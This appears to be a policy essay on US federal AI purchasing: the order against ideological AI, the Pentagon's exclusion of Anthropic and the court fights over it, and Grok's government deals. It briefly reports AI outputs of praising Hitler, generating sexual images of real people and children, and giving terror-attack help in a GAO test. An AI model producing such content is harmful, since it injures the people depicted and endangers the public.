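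For a government buyer, paired prompts based on its staff's work seem the most useful method, with refusal rates as a supplement. These prompts test the service the government pays for, whereas the opinions a questionnaire measures may never affect that service. GSA's clause provides for automated assessments, and paired prompts can be automated if an AI model grades the answers. But the grader can be biased too, so people from both political sides would need to check a sample of its scores.

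### Why a buyer may ask for even-handedness

A government has good reasons to care about political slant in the tools it buys. If an agency uses an LLM to summarise public comments on a proposed tax, the summary should include the arguments of both supporters and opponents. A government chatbot should answer a citizen's question about a benefit without political campaigning. The image model described in Trump's order gave false answers to historical questions, which is a defect whatever one thinks of diversity policies.

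The order applies only to AI that the government buys, whereas China's political content tests apply to chatbots offered to the public. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI works in the private market. Vendors may choose how to comply, and they get time to correct a breach before they owe decommissioning costs.

Some critics accept the basic aim. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that it was hard to object to the government testing models for bias. But she criticized GSA's clause for mentioning bias in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content", a term she could not define.

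### Why the criterion invites selective use

McSherry feared that the term could become code for refusing to work with a company because officials have labelled certain content ideological. The law firm Baker Botts similarly noted that the March draft gave no standard for separating ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. Some state laws push companies to test whether their systems treat demographic groups differently. Under the March wording, officials could have treated such a test as a sign of prohibited ideology. The final clause reduces this risk by dropping the ban on partisan judgments, but the order still contains that ban.

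The only dogma the order names as an example is one that Trump's party opposes. This doesn't make the order's complaint about inaccurate images wrong, but vendors can infer from it which slant officials are likely to look for. A model that leaned equally far to the right might attract less attention. A criterion that named no ideology and required the same score in both directions would be easier to defend.

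Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought that even the duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards objectivity left some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". But Anex-Ries considered the final clause much better than the drafts because it gives officials fewer opportunities to use it politically.

Officials could leave less room for political influence by publishing a test of models' outputs, which would measure the system itself, unlike an inquiry into what its developers intended. The rule's wording is public, but neither the order nor the memorandum sets a score that a model must reach. Although all vendors face the same general wording, the clause lets the government assess "other factors" of its own choosing, so it could examine one company's model for something it ignores in another's. A vendor can dispute the termination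 of its contract, but it will struggle to show that a finding of bias was wrong if nobody has defined the right score. The order itself creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

The rule may also affect people who never use a government chatbot. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) pointed out that the government buys enough to influence the whole industry. At the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

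How far the rule's effect spreads depends on how vendors comply. A company can cheaply give its government customers a separate system prompt and leave its public product unchanged. If compliance requires different training data, the company has to pay for a second model or sell the changed one to everyone. The final clause mentions training as well as configuration, so it does not rule out requiring changes to training. But it requires only reasonable efforts, and a vendor could argue that training a separate model would be unreasonable.

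### Enforcement so far

Critics have complained that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, breaches the neutrality rule. Will's October report on the final clause mentions no vendor that had lost a contract or paid decommissioning costs under the rule. That is weak evidence that none had, because the report covers the clause's wording, not how agencies have applied it.

Counting terminated contracts would miss some of the rule's effects. An official can suspend a model without ending the contract, or choose a rival when the contract runs out. A vendor may also change its model before anyone objects, especially if it cannot tell which answers would count as ideological.

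## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for everything the law allows. Officials relied on supply chain risk designations, which are findings that a supplier endangers government systems. These designations let agencies exclude the supplier's products. President Trump called Anthropic "woke" when he announced a wider ban, but he and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, objected to the company's terms and conduct. Neither accused Claude of giving politically slanted answers.

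A federal judge in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different statute.

### A contract with two restrictions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

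The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules than the commercial product. Users could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with it. But the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system rather than a person decides to use deadly force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own rules forbid it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the former and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth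 ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Both positions were defensible. Many people would prefer elected officials, rather than a company, to decide how an army fights, but a supplier may know better than its customer where its product fails.

From December, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes these exchanges as respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The dispute became public in January, when Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI in democracies and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

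Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats imply opposite views of Anthropic. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

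### The orders of 27 February and what followed

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He also said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that the military would move to "a better and more patriotic service".

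Some agencies obeyed that day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page memorandum, on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

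Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the Pentagon by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A court order in late March suspended most of the measures before anyone could check these estimates. But one partner had already replaced Claude with a rival model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in defence.

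The government's lawyers later abandoned much of what Hegseth had announced. They conceded that no statute let him forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they also told Lin that Pentagon contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. Under an ordinary licence, contractors could also use it to write software for a national security system. But Hegseth had not withdrawn his post by late August, and a company that relied on it would have thought it had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

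### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains exposed military technology to attack. The law covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or impair it. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

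The Secretary may exclude a supplier under § 3252 only after several steps:

- consulting procurement or other relevant officials
- obtaining a recommendation based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, which Pentagon regulations require
- determining in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
- explaining to committees of Congress which lesser measures he considered and why they would not work

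The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the Yale Journal on Regulation describes as rarely used. Its definition, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, also begins with sabotage and malicious functions, but it adds data extraction and ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

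The Act provides for notice and a chance to respond, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic immediately, on what Morse describes as urgent national security grounds in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Anthropic told the appeals court that it received the determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

Only the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit can hear a challenge to a designation under the 2018 Act. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a company has 60 days from the notice to file one. Anthropic filed there on 9 March and sued in California the same day over the § 3252 designation and the two orders of 27 February. Neither court could cancel the designation challenged in the other, so Anthropic had to win both cases to return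 to Pentagon work.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if Anthropic thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines, and that the Pentagon would have to rely on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Michael also explained why he thought the risk had become unacceptable. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operational decisions, used the negotiations for publicity, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also said its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. That complaint concerned a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's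 use in the operation.

Anthropic answered the technical point with sworn statements, which the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic has supplied a model, the company cannot access it, change it or switch it off, and the model does not change by itself. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the new model before approving it. Anthropic cannot see what military users type and has no technical way to enforce the two restrictions, which exist only in the contract.

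The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. In later briefs, the government's lawyers said that access to a running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They warned instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future model.

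They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. They argued that Anthropic differed from other AI companies because the Pentagon could not trust it.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped the government from enforcing the § 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February. In her 43-page opinion, she relied on the First Amendment and called the government's theory "Orwellian". She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) compared her opinion with the appeals court's response.

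On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims, without a trial because the important facts were undisputed.

Her first ground was retaliation for protected speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "ideology" and "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Some evidence supports this, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied the threat to the contract. But the press had covered the dispute by then, and Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern.

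Lin held that the government had not proved it would have taken the same steps without the speech. The breadth of the measures supports her conclusion, since a dispute over military contract terms does not explain a ban at the Treasury.

Lin also considered the more lenient test that the Supreme Court adopted for contractors in Umbehr, the case of the Kansas rubbish haulier. She decided it did not apply because the government had acted as a sovereign, not just as a customer, when it told private firms to boycott Anthropic. She thought Anthropic would win even under that test. She had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he had declined to answer yes or no.

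Lin's second ground was due process under the Fifth Amendment. Anthropic is a domestic company with a large federal business, and the government showed no emergency that prevented it from giving notice. She thought notice might have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the belief that it controlled models already in use.

Third, Lin found that the designation violated § 3252 itself. Congress wrote the statute to address covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth declared that no lesser measure was available, but there was no evidence that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. The regulation assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it instead. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the regulation had not changed. He was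 also the official negotiating with Anthropic.

She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, because the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Officials wrote them after Hegseth had announced the result and later changed them. Michael's "very close" email reinforced her view, though she said she did not need it to reach her conclusion.

Anthropic argued that Trump's order breached the separation of powers because neither a statute nor the Constitution let him order every agency to stop using its technology. The claim failed because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin instead faulted the order for punishing speech and giving the company no hearing, so she did not decide that a president can never order agencies to drop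 a supplier.

She also ruled in favor of agencies that had taken no action against Anthropic. On a separate claim that agencies had exceeded their legal authority, she ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, that had taken only provisional steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April a panel of three judges in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while they considered Anthropic's case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

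At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both concerns apply to every supplier's large language models, so they can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one against Anthropic. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk. The majority deferred more to the Pentagon because the question involved an assessment of national security.

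The decision then depended on the meaning of two verbs in the 2018 Act. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" and "deny", which appear in a definition alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", cover only hostile conduct. CCIA recounts that the majority instead gave them neutral dictionary meanings, reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". The majority wrote that the law was concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that controls its product to refuse certain uses can be a supply chain risk, even if it acts openly and for honest reasons.

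This reading makes practical sense, because a tool that stops working in battle causes the same harm whether its supplier is working for an adversary or objects to war. It fits less well with the technical evidence, which showed that Anthropic could not stop a model already in use. The majority's argument is stronger for future models and for contract terms that the company could try to enforce.

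The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. The full title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to contract terms, not speech. The statutes' different wording cannot explain this disagreement with Lin, since the same First Amendment applies in both courts. But the appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under § 4713, while Lin was also judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which were much broader and which the officials announced in openly hostile language.

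Judge Henderson dissented. She applied the same rules of interpretation, but also consulted the Act's legislative history, and concluded that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" and deliberate, deceptive subversion. She called the majority's version of the definition "sterilized". In her view, it made a supply chain risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

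The majority's definitions arguably cover some of what most people would call licence disputes. For example, a company might sell the Pentagon mapping software for training exercises only, and say that it will sue if a unit uses the software in combat. Under those definitions, the company is arguably planning to "deny" a function of its product. The Secretary could exclude the company if he found the risk serious enough, and the court would defer to much of his judgment in making that finding.

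### Whether ending the contract would have been enough

The government's best argument is that a military cannot depend on a supplier that may refuse during an operation. That risk exists even if Claude contains no secret switch. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander would want to make that call under fire. Officers might also hesitate if they were unsure whether the contract allowed an action. A Lawfare article on the ban also accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some concerns about the vendor's reliability.

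This is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier it liked. The Pentagon could have ended the contract for convenience without any finding against Anthropic, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier. Once the Pentagon had removed Claude, Anthropic's red lines would no longer have limited what military commanders could do.

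The government objected that ending its own contract would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, and the military did obtain Claude partly through other companies. But the government's lawyers had told Lin that the Pentagon could instruct contractors not to use Claude even where the § 3252 designation did not apply. The Pentagon could have written that instruction into its contracts without calling Anthropic a threat to national security. Lin also mentioned the ordinary rules for barring a contractor from federal work, which restrict subcontracts too. Those rules might not have helped, since they normally require misconduct or poor performance, and Anthropic's government customers had praised Claude.

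A designation works faster than changing many contracts one by one, and speed can matter in wartime. Still, the government's conduct did not suggest an emergency, since Michael was trying to sign a new contract with Anthropic the day after the designation. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, because replacing software takes time even when the danger is real.

In April White House officials also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. The government gave her no evidence to explain why it would seek help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

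The narrower remedy would therefore have met most of the Pentagon's stated need. The designation mainly added speed, wider coverage and an official statement that Anthropic was dangerous. That statement did nothing to make military systems safer, but it could frighten other customers and discourage other suppliers from refusing the Pentagon.

### What other companies accepted

In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the military. His January memorandum required the "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract, so a rival that signed a new contract presumably accepted that term. However, Lin's order does not reproduce any of these contracts, and what the rivals agreed to depends on the exact wording.

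OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, criticised the agreement in a memo to his staff on the day of the ban, which the news site The Information later published. He wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater", and accused them of lying about it.

Without seeing the terms of OpenAI's contract, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon treated the two companies alike. If OpenAI permitted every lawful use and relied on technical safeguards to prevent the worst ones, it made an offer that Anthropic would not make, and the Pentagon had a reason to prefer OpenAI. But if the Pentagon let OpenAI keep similar limits in different wording, it punished Anthropic for a position that it tolerated in OpenAI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting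 Anthropic in a personal capacity.

The criterion was also unclear beforehand. In his memorandum, Hegseth told suppliers which contract term he wanted, but the Pentagon had no published rule that refusing it would make a company a supply chain risk. The government ultimately relied on whether it trusted Anthropic rather than on a property of the company's model, so Anthropic could not have regained that trust by passing a test. In one brief, the government said that it worried about secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin inferred from this that accepting the term would not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion.

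Anthropic also depended on other parts of the government. In June 2026 an export order took two of its models offline, and a former Anthropic researcher lost a post at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Neither event proves anything about Hegseth's motives in March.

### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic could contest the exclusion before independent judges, but only after it had taken effect. The company also asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and the department had answered by 4 June. The court later combined a second petition with the first and rejected both, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

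On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It says he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. It also points to the conflict with Lin's decision and says the case raises questions of exceptional importance.

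The dispute over the two verbs may be Anthropic's best chance. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The full court could accept that argument without deciding why Hegseth acted or questioning his military judgment. If it did, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but it would need evidence of hostile intent before using the 2018 Act against a supplier.

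The full court had not acted on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they may have become prominent because the full court stepped in.

The exclusion under § 4713 remains in force for now, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Lin's ruling protects the company's business with civilian agencies and its private dealings with defence contractors. The government had appealed against her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

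## Grok in federal agencies and the evidence on politically connected suppliers

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, gained government business while Anthropic lost it, and accepted the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had refused. Federal campaign records show that Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. He then led the administration's cost-cutting drive until May 2025. Weeks later, Grok praised Hitler in public. Many critics concluded that Musk's connections had won contracts that his product did not deserve. Documents confirm that the White House intervened for Grok at least once, but they do not show how Grok scored on the government's own tests.

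### The Pentagon award of July 2025

Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), officials found Grok's training data hard to trace and its guardrails weak. They also thought xAI had not done enough to find flaws by attacking its own model. In November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed several models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the NSA's review is classified. Politics could have affected the earlier refusals too, since Musk was campaigning against Biden's party.

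Hegseth met Musk and an xAI team at the Pentagon on 21 May 2025, Taylor and Ulmer reported for Reuters. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. A former Pentagon contracting official said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" after the office had considered other companies for months, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

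The timing was embarrassing because on 8 July Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised and blamed a software update. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had also launched its newest model, Grok 4, without the system card that developers usually publish with a release. xAI published one in August.

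When reporters asked how the Pentagon had vetted the four models, an official replied that it would assess their risks during the prototype work, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The official described only testing after the award, which was a weakness in all four deals. The Decoder reports that the deals were also "other transaction" agreements, so the usual competition rules did not apply.

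The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents show many similarities between the four companies, which all agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models, forecast the risks of future ones and join simulated crises. The article does not explain why the Pentagon chose these four.

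Favouritism by Trump himself does not easily explain the July award, because he and Musk had fallen out publicly in June. But officials may have decided before the quarrel, or Hegseth may have had his own reasons to favour xAI.

### The 42-cent agreement

The purchasing agency GSA met xAI's representatives on 4 June 2025, and a reseller's agreement for Grok carried the note "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In August, GSA signed deals with xAI's main rivals. It also launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different models, but Grok was not among them. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report in which two sources said they believed Grok's antisemitic posts had ended the xAI deal.

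GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described a technical procedure that month. "We approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets," he said, adding that a safety board would then consider the results. GSA had not finished evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4. The agency said it was applying the same checks to every company and that a model's absence from the platform did not reflect a final decision.

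Later in August, the White House intervened. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, emailed staff: "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule is GSA's list of ready-negotiated contracts from which agencies can buy. Wired obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* summarises Wired's report. The email is the best documentary evidence of political involvement in the Grok deals. It does not show whether Grok had passed its evaluation by then, or whether the White House had made similar requests for other companies.

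On 25 September GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy Grok for 42 cents. The 18-month offer runs until March 2027 and was GSA's longest AI deal at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that GSA kept all these deals short so that no single model would dominate. Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported that Musk credited "President Trump and his administration" in the announcement.

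Grok's low price isn't evidence of special treatment. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) noted that OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year. Carahsoft's reseller guide, *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government*, gives a list price of $360 for a single annual licence. Several suppliers were clearly willing to lose money temporarily to get civil servants used to their products.

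Advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to block Grok, arguing that it violated the order requiring federal AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Their October letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), relied on Senate testimony by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. When Senator Jacky Rosen confronted him with Grok's antisemitic answers, he replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". The groups treat this as an official admission that Grok violated the order, but Kratsios condemned particular answers from the public chatbot and did not assess the product GSA was selling. His reply was still a good reason for GSA to publish its own test results, which the groups also requested.

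### Warnings from the agencies' own staff

Grok caused another scandal in January 2026, when users of Musk's social network X had it make sexual images of real people. Researchers estimated that it produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. xAI limited its image tools to paying customers. Lawfare contrasted the formal investigations in Europe with the response of US agencies, which kept using Grok and offered little public explanation.

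Some federal staff objected. A GSA team wrote in a report it circulated that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". That finding is limited to unguarded configurations, and an agency can add its own filters to a model. Futurism, summarising The Wall Street Journal's reporting, wrote that the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA. Managers told staff to put xAI's logo on USAi, GSA's testing platform, but in late February the platform still did not offer Grok, although GSA was selling it to agencies. Gruenbaum replied that GSA evaluated all models rigorously and had followed its established procedures with xAI.

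The Pentagon's responsible AI team sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government standards. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Johnson did not confirm this when the Journal asked. Also in February, xAI reached an agreement to put Grok on classified systems.

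The Pentagon had reasons unrelated to Musk's donations for wanting xAI as a supplier. It was about to lose Claude and needed suppliers that would accept its terms. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, doubted that Grok matched Claude in the abilities the military needs, but a weaker model can still be useful as a second source.

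### Where the deals stand in late 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, where Google's Gemini was already available. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three had clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. All three suppliers met the same standard, but it applies to the security of the system that stores and processes the data and doesn't measure whether a model invents facts or helps a user do something dangerous.

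The 42-cent price was still on GSA's list in June. In September, Musk shared a post saying Grok was helping to power America.gov, a new government website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) repeated the claim without other evidence.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that in a November test, Congress's audit body, the GAO, found that all four models produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. This partly supports Grok's defenders, because an agency that excluded Grok for this failure alone would have to exclude its main rivals too.

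### Whether xAI faced the same criteria

On paper, xAI received the same contract ceiling and data clearance as its rivals, and a similar price. The unequal treatment critics suspect would have happened earlier, when officials decided which companies to consider and whether to act on their own staff's warnings.

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, asked Hegseth in March for the classified agreement, his department's communications with Musk and details of any testing. In July Warren (2026) asked how the Pentagon had selected the eight companies and whether their terms were identical. She singled out Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model, and asked whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., a partner in 1789 Capital, an investment firm that has backed Reflection. Her question is not evidence that anyone did. But if the Pentagon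 chose a company with no public model, it cannot have relied on public test scores of a released product.

OpenAI's amended agreement has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out. The papers released for xAI and Google have no such section, but their classified-network contracts, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may contain one.

To judge whether officials held Grok to the criteria they applied to others, an investigator would need at least these records:

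- the scores of Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on GSA's evaluation sets, with dates and pass marks
- the safety board's decision on Grok and its response to the staff report
- the White House's message to GSA, and any similar messages about other suppliers
- the companies the Pentagon considered before July 2025, and when and why it added xAI
- the NSA's 2024 findings, with evidence of what xAI had fixed before Grok reached classified systems

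Grok's test scores matter most here. If Grok had passed by the time Gruenbaum wrote his email, the White House was hurrying a purchase that GSA could have justified anyway. If Grok had failed, or nobody had finished the test, politics replaced test performance as the basis for the purchase.

GSA told the public that it had a test but did not publish a pass mark, so it does poorly on the first of the four questions. Whitman's evaluation sets do measure the system, but nobody outside GSA can check whether it applied them equally to all suppliers. The right to contest a decision helps little here, because only suppliers who lose have it and these agreements did not shut out xAI's rivals, while the advocacy groups could only write letters.

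### Donations and ethics waivers

Musk's spending was exceptional, but other people and companies in AI also give money to politicians. Federal records show that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had given $500,000 to Biden's inauguration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, has given millions to Democratic causes. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI regulation.

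In his leaked memo attacking OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Amodei blamed the administration's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump. He later apologised for the memo's tone. The donors kept their contracts and Anthropic lost its own, which broadly fits his theory, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic was also the company that refused the contract term.

Conflicts of interest can matter even without donations. A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless whoever appointed them grants a waiver because the interest is too small to compromise their work. In 2025, the White House gave two such waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. That November, The New York Times counted 449 AI-linked holdings among his investments. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules.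 Outsiders can at least use a published waiver to see which conflicts to look for. They had less information about Musk, because the White House said he would recuse himself from conflicts and kept his financial disclosure confidential.

### What studies of connected suppliers find

Politically connected companies often win more contracts, but that alone doesn't show that connections are the cause, because a large, capable supplier can afford both good engineers and good lobbyists. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* found that the data company Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril had increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. Those figures don't show whether the two companies gained from political access or from better products. Researchers therefore look for events that change a company's connections without changing what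 it sells.

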